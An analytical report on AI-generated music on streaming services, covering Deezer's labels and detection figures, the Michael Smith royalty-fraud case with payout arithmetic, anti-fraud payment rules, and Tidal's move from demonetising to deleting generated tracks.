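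About twice as many people want labels as want a filter. That fits Deezer's choice to make hiding generated music optional, though agreeing to a label in a survey is easy, and few people would say they prefer not to know. The public is stricter than Deezer about payment. In 2025, 69% of respondents thought fully generated music should earn less than human music.

The 80% in the second survey also wanted labels on AI-assisted music, which Deezer's label does not cover. A single label for generated and AI-assisted music would hide a distinction many respondents make. While 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, 45% accepted using it to produce, mix or master one.

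Opinion varies by country. In Brazil, 61% of respondents called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed. In the United States, the share fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%.

Deezer put the most emphasis on a different finding, that 74% of streaming users believe they have no fully generated music in their playlists but 57% of people do. The 74% comes from the survey, while the 57% comes from Deezer's records on a different group, about 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 from other services and brought their music libraries along. If both figures held for the same population, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their playlists (74 + 57 − 100). But nobody asked the people who switched what they believed, and they may not be typical of streaming users.

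Having "at least one" generated track is also a low bar. Suppose everyone's library holds 500 songs and one song in 600 is generated. If the generated songs are scattered at random, 57% of libraries will contain at least one. Detector errors add a few more. If the detector wrongly flags 1 human song in 10,000, about 5% of entirely human libraries of that size would seem to contain a generated track. So the 57% could occur even if generated music is a very small part of what people save.

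### Whether keeping tracks out of recommendations works

Generated tracks made up about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in June 2025, and Deezer still gave that figure in November. In January 2026 it reported "up to 3%", and it has reported 1–3% since. Unless Deezer changed how it counts, the share of streams at least doubled around the turn of the year. It then stayed between 1% and 3% while daily uploads rose by half.

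The consumption share could have tripled without leaving this range. But the number of tracks Deezer has flagged also tripled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so the average generated track now gets fewer plays than it did, unless the share rose from the bottom of the range to the top.

Deezer (2026) attributes the low share to its "industry-unique measures", and in its July announcement the company explicitly gives exclusion from recommendations as the reason. Its figures can't confirm this because the earliest available share, 0.5% in June 2025, dates from at least two months after the exclusion began.

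Deezer also sells its detector, which it has licensed to other companies since January 2026. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* names two customers, the French royalty society Sacem and the Hungarian performers' royalty society EJI. The magazine Billboard uses the detector to check its charts. Both a rise in AI-generated uploads and evidence that detection keeps them under control make the detector more valuable.

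The upload figures have some outside support, since Tidal's count averaged 43% over 90 days. Deezer's claims about its role deserve more caution. In October 2026 it still called itself the only streaming service to label generated music, but Music In Africa had reported in April that Qobuz, another French service, began detecting and tagging it in February.

A distributor can send the same file to many services at once, so an uploader has little reason to stop just because one service won't recommend the song. The rise in uploads therefore doesn't show that the policy failed.

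The low consumption share might mean that few people want these tracks. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public in 2025 that his team had wondered whether they were seeing a new niche genre or a change in young people's taste. They found neither, and he described much of the material as essentially spam. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a survey by the music data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as people who had been positive turned negative.

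Apple Music offers a rough comparison. It relies on labels and distributors to tag generated music, and says such music makes up less than 0.5% of listening. If 85% of the plays on Deezer's generated tracks are fraudulent, genuine plays make up a similar share of its streams, between 0.15% and 0.45%. If Deezer's exclusion were keeping generated tracks from a large audience, one would expect a bigger gap between the two services, though Apple may restrict these tracks in ways it hasn't announced or may count streams differently.

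New subscribers' playlists suggest that there is some demand for generated tracks. In June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported that 43% of people switching from other services had generated tracks in their playlists, and the figure had risen to 57% by October. The same figure is missing for people who have used Deezer for years, though Deezer has the data to calculate it. If it is also 57%, excluding generated tracks from recommendations isn't keeping many of them out of playlists, but if it is only 20%, the exclusion is probably working, provided the two groups have similar tastes and similar numbers of saved songs.

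An experiment would be more convincing. Deezer could let its software recommend flagged tracks like any others to a random 1% of subscribers, then compare their listening with everyone else's. Counting plays wouldn't be enough, because people often let whatever comes next run, so Deezer would also need to compare skips and saves with those for human songs by equally unknown artists. The test might well show that generated songs have an audience, since Lanternier told Terroy that listeners replay them "like any normal song if they like them", though they become less attached to the artists.

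Deezer could test the exclusion more easily with past data. Whenever it updates its detector to recognise a new generator, there is a known date after which that generator's tracks can no longer be recommended. If their plays from real accounts then drop sharply while plays of similar human tracks hold steady, the exclusion is working. If their plays barely change, few listeners had been finding them through recommendations.

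## Royalty fraud with generated songs

Stream manipulation means playing tracks with bots or hired accounts to collect royalties or climb charts. The practice is older than generated music, but generators added a nearly unlimited supply of songs to play. Keeping generated songs out of recommendations has no effect on bots, which play whatever their owners choose.

### How fake plays take money from other artists

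Most music services pay by this formula:

payment for a track = royalty pool × streams of that track ÷ all streams

The royalty pool is usually a percentage of the service's revenue, so extra plays don't make it bigger. Suppose a service has a pool of $1 million and its listeners play 200 million songs in a month, so each play earns half a cent. If someone adds 10 million fake plays, the same $1 million is split across 210 million plays, and each earns about 0.48 cents.

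| | Streams | Payment without fake plays | Payment with fake plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star | 20,000,000 | $100,000 | $95,238 |
| A working band | 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $4,762 |
| A new singer | 2,000 | $10.00 | $9.52 |
| All other artists | 178,998,000 | $894,990 | $852,371 |
| The fraudster | 10,000,000 | $0 | $47,619 |

Every honest artist loses the same percentage, which is the number of fake streams divided by all streams (10 million ÷ 210 million, or 4.8%). The new singer loses 48 cents, too little to notice. The service pays out the same million dollars with or without the fraud, and it gains some subscribers if the bots run on paid accounts.

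The best-documented case involves Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), explains that American streaming services pay royalties from two pools. One pays for recordings and reaches artists through labels and distributors, while the other pays songwriters, partly through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects their streaming royalties. A person who claims to have both written and recorded a song collects from both pools on every fake play. The money then passes through several organisations, any of which might notice something odd.

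### Why the fraud needs many songs

In a Danish fraud case involving a small catalogue, 244 of one man's tracks received 5.5 million plays in one week, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*. That is about 3,200 plays per track per day for someone with no public following.

Smith's bots could produce nearly as many plays, about 4.6 million a week by his 2017 estimate. The difference was the number of songs he eventually had. The table divides his estimate of 661,440 plays a day among catalogues of different sizes.

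| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13,229 |
| 1,000 | 661 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

A song with three plays a day looks like the work of any unknown musician. Smith understood this, and the indictment quotes him complaining in May 2019 that "if we get too many streams on one song it comes down".

The indictment overstates the effect of spreading fake streams across many songs. According to the indictment, a billion fake streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only "a couple" of plays. A billion streams divided among 50,000 songs is 20,000 plays each, or about 55 a day even over a full year.

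Spreading plays across many songs does not by itself hide the totals for each account or payee. By Smith's estimate, each account played about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, which no person does. The money from all those songs went to Smith. According to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), citing the Justice Department, his tracks drew 80.9 million plays from YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue drew 9.3 million. A check on individual songs could easily miss this, but adding up plays by payee should have put him near the top of the list, unless he had divided the catalogue among enough names and distributors to prevent it.

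### United States v. Michael Smith

Smith started in 2017 without AI. He used a small catalogue of his own music, then a music publicist's catalogue. He also tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but none of this gave him enough songs.

On 20 October 2017, he emailed himself a breakdown of what the operation could earn:

- 52 cloud computing accounts × 20 bot accounts on each = 1,040 bot accounts
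- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day
- $3,307.20 × 365 days = $1,207,128 a year

The sums are correct, but they are a projection one man made a year before his bots played their first generated song, so they don't measure what the AI scheme earned.

The scheme was attractive because each account would earn far more than it cost. At 636 streams a day and $0.005 per stream, an account would bring in $95.40 over a 30-day month. Smith used family plans, which are the cheapest way to buy many accounts. If a plan cost $15 a month for six people, each account would cost him $2.50 a month, which it would earn back in less than a day.

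The generated songs came from the chief executive of an AI music company, whom the indictment doesn't name. Under a contract from February 2019, the company was to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum price, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. The supplier wrote to Smith that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The files were named with random strings of letters and numbers, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist "Calm Baseball".

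By June 2019, Smith was reporting about $110,000 a month, slightly more than he had projected in 2017. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That works out to 0.3 cents per play, below the half cent he had assumed. It also implies roughly 2 million plays a day, three times his original estimate. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

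Smith took years to collect hundreds of thousands of generated songs. Deezer now receives 200,000 in less than three days.

Several companies noticed him along the way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor tells Smith that one of his songs fits the usual pattern of streaming abuse. He denies any intention of fraud. |
| October 2018 | The same distributor says that several stores have reported abuse and that it plans to remove all his releases. He calls this "absolutely wrong and crazy". The bots begin playing generated songs at about the same time. |
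| March 2019 | A streaming service tells another distributor that it believes Smith has committed fraud. He demands that the service reinstate his music and complains that it is withholding his money. |
| March and April 2023 | The MLC stops paying him and confronts him. His representatives insist that he composed the songs himself. |
| September 2024 | Federal prosecutors charge him. |

Novaknown argues that the warnings taught Smith how to avoid detection. He sent his email asking for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" on 4 October 2018, after the March warning. The distributor's second warning could have come before or after the email, because the indictment dates it only "in or about" that month. The article also says that the streaming services' payouts "kept flowing for six more years". That can't be true of all the services, given the 2019 complaint about withheld money,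 but enough of them kept paying for the scheme to continue.

An innocent musician would have written much the same denials as Smith. In 2019, he told the streaming service that it had given him no proof and no chance to defend himself, and that he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. Musicians do hire such companies without knowing that they use bots. Explaining the evidence would help other fraudsters avoid detection, but an honest customer can't answer an accusation without seeing the evidence for it.

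The MLC got further than the others, and iMusician, a distributor, credits it with an important part in uncovering the scheme. It had asked about both the plays and how one man could write so much music. One of Smith's representatives replied in March 2023 that "Mike is the 'human' author!" and another message in April said Smith had clearly shown that the works were not AI-generated. Both statements were false. A good detector would have helped here, but it would have shown only where the songs came from, and the fraud lay in the plays. heise online's *AI streaming fraud* points out that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with uploading AI-generated songs.

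The indictment charged Smith with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, and alleged that he had made more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026, he pleaded guilty to the first count, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He will then serve two years of supervised release, according to Cowen's *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (2026).

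Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, and the defence had asked for no prison time. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that manipulators see little legal risk in what they do. They had some reason to think so, since this was the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States. The Danish man was also sentenced to 18 months, which an appeal court raised to two years.

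Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful harm. They were probably right about the amounts, since eight million dollars over seven years comes to very little per person when spread over everyone who earned royalties on several large services. But anyone who steals from a royalty pool could make the same argument, however much they take, because the payout formula spreads the loss across everyone paid from it. Koeltl answered that "the victims are the artists", according to Novaknown.

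### What Deezer's 85% figure covers

Smith's case alone doesn't show how common such fraud is. The usual evidence for its prevalence is Deezer's finding that up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025.

Deezer measured this itself, on its own service. Wendel's announcement refers to "stream manipulation of any kind" but doesn't explain how Deezer defines or identifies it. One of Smith's distributors defined it as any plays, "by human or non-human means", that did not represent genuine listening. That covers bots, but it could also cover fans who leave an album playing overnight with the sound off to push it up the charts. For generated tracks by invented artists, bots are the more likely explanation.

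The figure also depends on how well Deezer detects fake plays. The true figure would be higher if Deezer counts some fake plays as genuine, and lower if it flags unusual but real listening, such as someone playing the same generated rain sounds for eight hours every night.

Generated tracks get 1–3% of Deezer's streams. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to generated tracks makes up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

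That range is only approximate. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, perhaps from the worst month. If the average was 70%, genuine listening would be twice as high, between 0.3% and 0.9%. The two figures also come from different periods. The 85% is for 2025, when Deezer reported a consumption share of only 0.5% for much of the year, and the 1–3% is mostly for 2026. Still, no plausible adjustment would make generated music a large part of what Deezer's subscribers choose to hear.

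Wendel goes further, concluding that fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading these tracks. The 85% figure can't support that, because it counts plays, not people. If a hundred people uploaded generated songs, and one of them ran bots that produced 8,500 plays while the other 99 got 1,500 real plays between them, 85% of the plays would be fraudulent but only 1% of the uploaders would have committed fraud.

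Tidal's figures are also evidence against the idea that most uploads are for fraud. Over three months, 96% of its tagged tracks had no streams, so nobody was collecting royalties on them there. Their owners may have run bots only on bigger services, but many probably just made some songs and hoped people would listen.

### Excluding fake plays and fining for them

The most direct remedy is to leave fake plays out of the formula. If the service in the first example catches all 10 million fake plays, it divides the pool by 200 million again and the new singer gets the full $10. If it catches 8 million, it divides by 202 million and the singer gets $9.90.

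Deezer and Apple Music both exclude streams they identify as manipulated. RouteNote's *Apple Music two billion fraudulent streams in 2025* reports that Apple found and stopped paying for as many as 2 billion streams that year, and that fraud made up less than 0.5% of listening. In *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, Ross (2026) reports that Apple's Oliver Schusser valued those streams at about $17 million, which works out to about 0.85 cents each. Not all of them were plays of generated music.

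Outside estimates are much higher. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told WIPO Magazine that fraud takes at least $1 billion a year out of royalties. He values each percent of the market at a couple of hundred million dollars, so $1 billion would be about five percent, or ten times Apple's figure. Apple can count only the fraud it catches, and Hayduk has a commercial reason to estimate high. The true figure may well be between the two, and it surely varies by service.

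Excluding fake plays from royalties is a weak deterrent on its own, because a fraudster who is caught loses only the cost of the accounts and can try again, recovering that cost with a few undetected plays. Apple therefore also charges a penalty. Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reports that the penalty began in 2022 at 5% to 25% of the royalties the fake plays would have earned. Apple doubled it to between 10% and 50% in February 2026. Someone who tries to claim $1 million with fake streams now gets none of it and owes up to $500,000.

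How much difference that makes depends on how many fake plays the service catches. Let *p* be the share it catches, *f* the penalty and *c* the fraudster's costs, both as a fraction of the royalties claimed. The fraudster keeps 1 − *p*, pays a penalty of *pf* and spends *c*. The fraud stops being profitable when

p = (1 − c) ÷ (1 + f)

Smith spent about $1.3 million on the debit cards behind his accounts and agreed to pay 15% of his royalties for the songs. Together, these costs were around 30% of the $8 million he took.

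| Penalty | Share the service must catch if fraud costs nothing | Share it must catch if costs are 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% |
| 25% (Apple's old maximum) | 80% | 56% |
| 50% (Apple's new maximum) | 67% | 47% |

So even Apple's highest penalty works only if Apple catches about half of all fake plays, and it must now catch a larger share because generated songs have become much cheaper since 2019. The calculation also assumes that the fraudster pays the penalty, but a person with a false name and a prepaid card may disappear.

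The evidence that penalties work comes from Apple. HipHop-N-More's *Apple Music to Impose Double Penalty Over Streaming Frauds* (2026) reports that the company had claimed a 30% fall in manipulation by 2023, a year after it introduced penalties. This is encouraging, but Apple can measure only the fraud it detects, so the fall could also mean that fraudsters had learned to hide better. Apple has now doubled the penalties, which suggests that plenty of fraud remained under the original ones.

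Deezer's experience raises a similar doubt about whether excluding manipulated streams from royalties deters fraud. If the company refuses to pay for these streams, it is strange that manipulators kept playing generated tracks heavily throughout 2025. Perhaps enough plays go undetected to make the fraud worthwhile. Or perhaps the same bots play the same songs on many services, and their owners don't bother to leave out the ones that pay badly.

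### Making distributors pay

Streaming services have no direct relationship with most of the people who upload songs, so they charge the label or distributor for artificial streams. Apple's *Measuring Impact*, a page for labels and distributors, describes daily reports of flagged streams, monthly reports of excluded streams, and financial reports that show what Apple has deducted from royalties for manipulation. Spotify announced in late 2023 that it would charge labels and distributors for each track where it found flagrant artificial streaming. Distributors put the charge at about €10 per track per month and began passing it on to their customers.

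There is a good argument for fining distributors. A distributor that charges uploaders an annual fee earns money from every new customer, including fraudulent ones, and without fines it has little reason to look closely. Smith dealt with at least three distributors. In March 2023, five years after the first of them had warned him, another accepted his promise not to engage in fraudulent streaming. The MLC stopped paying him that same month. The threat of a large fine might have led the distributor to make inquiries before accepting his promise.

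A distributor facing a fine also has little reason to defend a small customer. Suppose a singer pays a promotion company $50 to get a song onto playlists, and the company uses bots. The song has earned the singer perhaps $3. The distributor is fined €10 over a customer worth about $20 a year, and it has no good way to find out who hired the bots. Its cheapest option is to pass on the fine and take the song down. Apple warns musicians that anyone selling plays is unauthorised, but that advice doesn't help a singer whose song a stranger has added to a playlist that bots play.

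A record company can absorb such a fine and has staff to dispute it. An appeal process and access to some evidence matter more to independent musicians than the size of the fine.

### Minimum streams

Since early 2024, Spotify has also required a track to reach 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months before it earns recording royalties. The money that tracks below this minimum would have earned goes to the tracks that qualify. Spotify said at the time that tracks below the minimum earned an average of about three cents a month, and that this money often never reached the artist because distributors set minimum withdrawal amounts.

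The rule makes it harder to spread fake plays thinly across many songs. A bot network that produces 241 million plays a year, as Smith projected, could keep at most 241,000 songs at the threshold of 1,000 plays a year. The limit is tighter when each song's plays are divided between services. If Smith's 4 billion plays were spread evenly across 200,000 songs over five years, each song got about 4,000 a year, or 1,000 on each of four services, which is right at the threshold. A scheme like his could survive the rule with a smaller catalogue, but each song would then get more plays and be more conspicuous.

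The 1,000-stream minimum probably discourages fraud that spreads a few plays across each of many tracks. It has no effect on generated songs that nobody plays, because those earned nothing anyway. Some of the money it takes from small tracks goes to any fraudulent tracks that pass 1,000 streams undetected.

How much human musicians lose depends on how their plays are spread across their songs. At 0.3 cents a play, one song with 36,000 plays earns $108. A songwriter with 40 songs that get 900 plays each has the same total but earns nothing from the recordings. Nobody could live on $108, and for most people the principle matters more than the money, but the second songwriter might fairly ask what the rule has to do with fraud. Jazz musicians, composers and others with many seldom-played pieces are most likely to be in this position.

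### Artist-centred payment

Deezer and Universal Music, the largest record company, took another approach in 2023. Their artist-centred model counts some plays more than once. An artist with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners gets double weight, and so do songs that listeners actively seek out. The formula becomes

payment for a track = royalty pool × (weight × streams of the track) ÷ (sum of weight × streams for all tracks)

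Suppose a pool of $700 covers 100,000 streams. The table uses only the first of the two doublings.

| | Streams | Weight | Paid by streams alone | Paid with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established artists | 60,000 | 2 | $420 | $525.00 |
| Small human artists | 20,000 | 1 | $140 | $87.50 |
| Fake artists played by bots | 20,000 | 1 | $140 | $87.50 |

The fraudster and the small human artists each lose 37.5% of their income, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. All the money they lose goes to the established artists. The largest record company helped to design the model, which may help explain this result.

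It isn't a strong defence against a large operation either. Someone with 10,000 bot accounts, as Smith had at times, can give an artist more than 500 listeners. Deezer's 85% figure comes from the second full year after it announced the model, so the weights clearly didn't drive manipulators elsewhere. Deezer removes the fake plays it detects anyway, so it's hard to say what the weights add.

User-centred payment, a different change to the formula, would do much more against bots. It divides each subscriber's money only among the songs that subscriber played. The streaming service SoundCloud introduced a version of this in 2021. Under the usual formula, one of Smith's accounts, which cost $2.50 a month, could draw $95.40 a month from the common pool. Under user-centred payment, if 70% of the subscription went to royalties, the account could return at most $1.75 a month no matter how many songs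 it played, so every bot account would lose money.

This wouldn't stop someone who takes over real subscribers' accounts, or who wants a place in the charts rather than royalties. It would also move money between honest artists, from those whose fans play music all day to those whose fans play a few albums a month. Labels with many artists in the first group have a reason to oppose it that is unrelated to fraud.

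These rules apply to both human and generated songs. Some services have also started to withhold royalties from songs because they are generated. Tidal has done this since June 2026, and YouTube has excluded generated music from its subscription payouts. This removes the reason to run bots on songs that the service recognises as generated. But bots can also play human recordings, as Smith's did for a year before he bought his first generated song.

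## Tidal: from labels and no royalties to deletion

Tidal stopped paying royalties on AI-generated songs in the summer of 2026. That should have reduced uploads if people upload these songs mainly for money. By November, Tidal was still receiving so many that it decided to delete them all.

Tidal is a subscription service that the rapper Jay-Z relaunched in 2015. Since 2021 its majority owner has been Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company.

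### Labels, no royalties and an off switch

On 29 June 2026, Tidal announced that it would put an "AI" badge on tracks it detected as fully AI-generated, starting on 15 July, and pay no royalties for them. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reported that royalties ended on the day of the announcement, but Tidal's own help page gave 15 July for both changes. Tidal also told distributors to identify AI-generated tracks before delivering them, and the music site Stereogum reported that Tidal was setting up automatic tools to remove impersonations.

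At that point Tidal did not object to AI-generated music itself. It told 404 Media that artists "should have the freedom to create with AI tools", and two AI-generated acts, The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust, stayed on the service.

By August, Tidal subscribers could use a setting to block tracks labelled as AI-generated, which would then not play or appear in their recommendations. Tidal could apparently still recommend these tracks to anyone who left the setting alone. Deezer, by contrast, keeps AI-generated tracks out of all users' recommendations.

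Tidal also clarified over the summer that its rule covers recordings, not compositions, so a human band can record a song written by a chatbot and collect royalties for it. If someone spends a month writing lyrics but has Suno do all the singing and playing, the recording apparently counts as fully generated and earns no royalties.

### The November figures

Tidal announced the ban on 24 November. Its music lead, Robert Andersen, said that labels and demonetisation had not been enough "to stem the tide", according to Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026). From 9 December, Tidal will reject new fully generated tracks and start deleting existing ones, and it forbids distributors to deliver any more. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) gives the fullest figures.

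| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 43% | Generated share of deliveries over the previous 90 days |
| Over 60% | Generated share of deliveries on 6 November |
| About 27 million | Tracks in the catalogue with an AI tag, or 6.3% of the total |
| 94% | Tagged tracks that Tidal attributes to Suno |
| 96% | Tagged tracks with no plays in three months |
| Over 65,000 | Tracks already removed as suspected impersonations |
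| 29 million | Tracks that Andersen expects to delete by early 2027 |
| 80,000–85,000 | Tracks that Andersen expects to reject each day |

None of these figures predates the June policy. They show that generated tracks were still arriving in bulk, but not whether ending royalties for them changed how many arrived.

Boles points out that nobody has explained the gap between 27 million tagged tracks and 29 million deletions. New uploads probably account for most of it. At about 82,500 AI-generated tracks a day, Tidal would have received 1.2 million more in the fifteen days between the announcement and the ban, and rounding could account for much of the rest.

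That delivery rate slightly weakens the 96% figure. Ninety days of deliveries come to 7.4 million tracks, so more than a quarter of the tagged tracks had been on Tidal for less than three months and had less time to find a listener. Houghton misreads the figure as meaning that 96% of listeners ignore generated music. Tidal anticipated the objection that new human songs start slowly too. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the company as accepting that "not all songs catch on immediately" but arguing that the scale makes this case different.

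The day when generated tracks made up 60% of deliveries is hard to interpret. If human musicians delivered their usual 110,000 or so tracks, Tidal received about 165,000 generated ones, twice the average. A distributor could have sent a backlog all at once.

### Why generated tracks kept arriving

One explanation is that nobody was specifically choosing to send AI-generated tracks to Tidal. Distributors send the same file to many services at once, and leaving Tidal out would take an extra step and save the uploader nothing.

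Uploaders of generated tracks don't seem to choose services based on pay. Deezer pays for genuine plays of these tracks, and its detector finds nearly 90,000 of them a day. Tidal pays nothing for them and expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day. The comparison is rough because the two services use different detectors, but the gap would probably be much bigger if pay determined where people uploaded.

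Another explanation is that other services still pay. Justin Ray, who wrote the Hypebot piece, blames Spotify and Apple Music for still dividing royalties by streams with generated tracks in the pool. Tidal is certainly far smaller than Spotify, which fits this explanation well. Suppose a Suno user hopes to earn $100 a year across all services, including $1 from Tidal. The June policy reduces that to $99, which is no reason to stop. The $1 is a guess, because Boles found no subscriber numbers for Tidal in any of the reports.

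Ray mentions one artist who uploaded 60,000 tracks, each generated for under two cents, or less than $1,200 in total. Michael Smith's fake streams earned roughly 0.3 cents per play. At that rate, a two-cent track pays for itself after seven plays on any service without a minimum play count for royalties. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music*, which Ray cites, predicts that this kind of uploading will become self-sustaining as generation gets cheaper.

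These explanations are mostly compatible. Because distributors send each upload to every service, an uploader's decision depends on income from all of them, and Tidal's share is too small to change it. The June policy is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if Spotify and Apple also stopped paying.

I would not expect uploads to stop even then, except that nobody has tried it, and the evidence on motives points both ways.

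According to iMusician, Tidal said in June that its inboxes were full of generated music uploaded "purely for financial gain". Yet nearly all of the tagged tracks had no plays on Tidal, so they weren't earning their makers money there. Some makers may simply enjoy having a song on a streaming service.

Tidal could partly test this with its own data. The June policy also barred generated tracks from earning money on Tidal Upload, where musicians post tracks without a distributor. If generated uploads there fell sharply after June while distributors' deliveries of generated tracks stayed high, then pay does matter to people who choose Tidal in particular.

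### What deletion adds

Landymore writes that generated tracks would have reduced musicians' revenue if Tidal had not removed them. But the June policy had already prevented this loss for tracks that Tidal had recognised as generated. Ray considers either removal from the catalogue or exclusion from the royalty pool acceptable, and Tidal had already been excluding recognised tracks from the pool for months. Deletion therefore adds protection for royalties only if it also leads Tidal to catch tracks it previously missed.

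The stronger argument for deletion is that withholding royalties does little to reduce clutter and deception. Tidal also has to store the unpaid tracks. But it was already removing suspected impersonations under the June rules, and it could have kept labelled tracks out of recommendations and search by default. It seems to have gone straight from an optional filter to deletion without trying that.

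Deletion also removes the roughly one million tagged tracks that had at least one play. A subscriber who likes Breaking Rust could ignore the badge before, but will now have to listen elsewhere.

The ban also gives uploaders a reason not to label AI tracks. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) explains that Tidal will remove tracks that distributors have labelled as AI-generated as well as those that its own tools detect. A truthful label now guarantees rejection, while an unlabelled track might get through and earn royalties as human music. Uploaders could also easily describe a track as AI-assisted. The distributor Madverse, according to its *AI Music Policy*, accepts tracks made with paid Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs plans if a human remains "the creative force", which is harder to check than a subscription.

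Tidal won't begin deleting until 9 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Boles suggests watching whether the 43% share falls after the deadline. Comparing it with Deezer's share over the same weeks would help explain any fall. If only Tidal's share falls, distributors are probably filtering their deliveries to Tidal. If both fall, people may be uploading fewer generated tracks, or distributors may be refusing them altogether.

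### How many human tracks a small error rate deletes

Tidal's detector comes from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French institute Ircam, which claims a false positive rate below 0.02%. That is at most one human track in 5,000. To turn it into a number of musicians' tracks, we first need the number of human tracks Tidal receives:

- All deliveries: 82,500 generated tracks ÷ 0.43 = about 192,000 a day
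- Human deliveries: 192,000 − 82,500 = about 110,000 a day
- Wrongly rejected: 110,000 × 0.0002 = about 22 a day, or 8,000 a year

If 27 million AI-generated tracks make up 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, it holds about 429 million tracks, about 402 million of them made by humans. At an error rate of 0.02%, Tidal would delete about 80,000 human-made tracks.

That total looks too high. For years, streaming services have advertised catalogues of a little over 100 million songs. Adding all uploads since the start of 2025, at the rates Deezer reports, brings that to only about 200 million. Tidal may be counting duplicates and regional versions that it leaves out of its advertised figure. If the catalogue has 200 million tracks, about 13% would be AI-generated, and the detector would wrongly delete about 35,000 human tracks.

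The error rate is a bigger uncertainty. Ircam has also advertised a rate of "less than 1%", and the independent test by Liu and colleagues implied about 2%.

| False positive rate | Human tracks rejected a day | Deleted from a catalogue of 429 million | Deleted from a catalogue of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22 | 80,000 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 4 million | 1.7 million |
| 2% | 2,200 | 8 million | 3.5 million |

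The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. If it were right, millions of Tidal's 27 million tags would be wrong, and musicians would surely have noticed losing royalties on that scale. Tidal may also use a stricter threshold than the test did. But the top row is based entirely on what the vendor says.

These errors will be concentrated among certain artists. A detector that misclassifies one of a bedroom producer's tracks as AI-generated may well do the same to the next ten, because the producer uses the same software and effects each time. Eight thousand wrongly rejected tracks a year could therefore leave a few hundred people barely able to release anything on Tidal.

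Tidal could avoid most of the catalogue errors simply by exempting tracks it received before 2023. Suno released its first song generator that year, so a recording that Tidal has held since 2015 can't have come from it. If three quarters of the human catalogue arrived before 2023, the exemption would cut wrongful deletions from 80,000 to 20,000.

### Appeals

In June, Tidal told musicians to contact its support team about wrong labels and said it might consider information about how they had made the track. By August it had a dedicated form, with an option for tracks "wrongly tagged as AI". Under Tidal's instructions, anyone can appeal if Tidal misidentified their track and they "did not use AI to create the recording".

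That wording leaves out people the rules are supposed to protect. A singer who used AI to clean up a vocal has made an AI-assisted track, which Tidal allows, but can't truthfully say that no AI was involved.

Boles found no mention of an appeals process in the reports on the ban and wants Tidal to publish one before 9 December. The August form may still work for tracks that already carry a tag, since their makers can see the badge and complain before Tidal deletes anything. But if Tidal flags a new song as AI-generated, it will reject the song on arrival, and the musician may find out only when it fails to appear on release day.

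Other companies have promised more in writing. MusicHub, a distributor, acknowledges that false detections happen and gives users seven days after a rejection to start an appeal, which includes filling out a form about how they used AI. Traxsource, a music store, promises a "rebuttal process" for wrong labels, though it was still working out the details.

The genuine appeals should be manageable if Ircam's figure is right, since reviewing 22 a day at fifteen minutes each takes less than six hours. But uploaders of generated songs can appeal too. If only 1% do, Tidal gets another 825 appeals a day, and fewer than 3% of all appeals come from wrongly rejected musicians. Reviewers would need evidence such as the separate recordings of each instrument, which a working musician usually has but may have lost for an album from ten years ago.

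### Bandcamp's broader ban

Bandcamp banned generated music before Tidal, which Andersen called the first streaming service to do so. According to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), Bandcamp announced on Reddit on 13 January that it would no longer allow music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI". It also banned using AI to imitate other artists or styles. Qobuz may have been earlier than Tidal too. The Fader (2026) reported in June that Qobuz already prohibited generated music, but Giella describes Qobuz as labelling it and keeping it out of recommendations.

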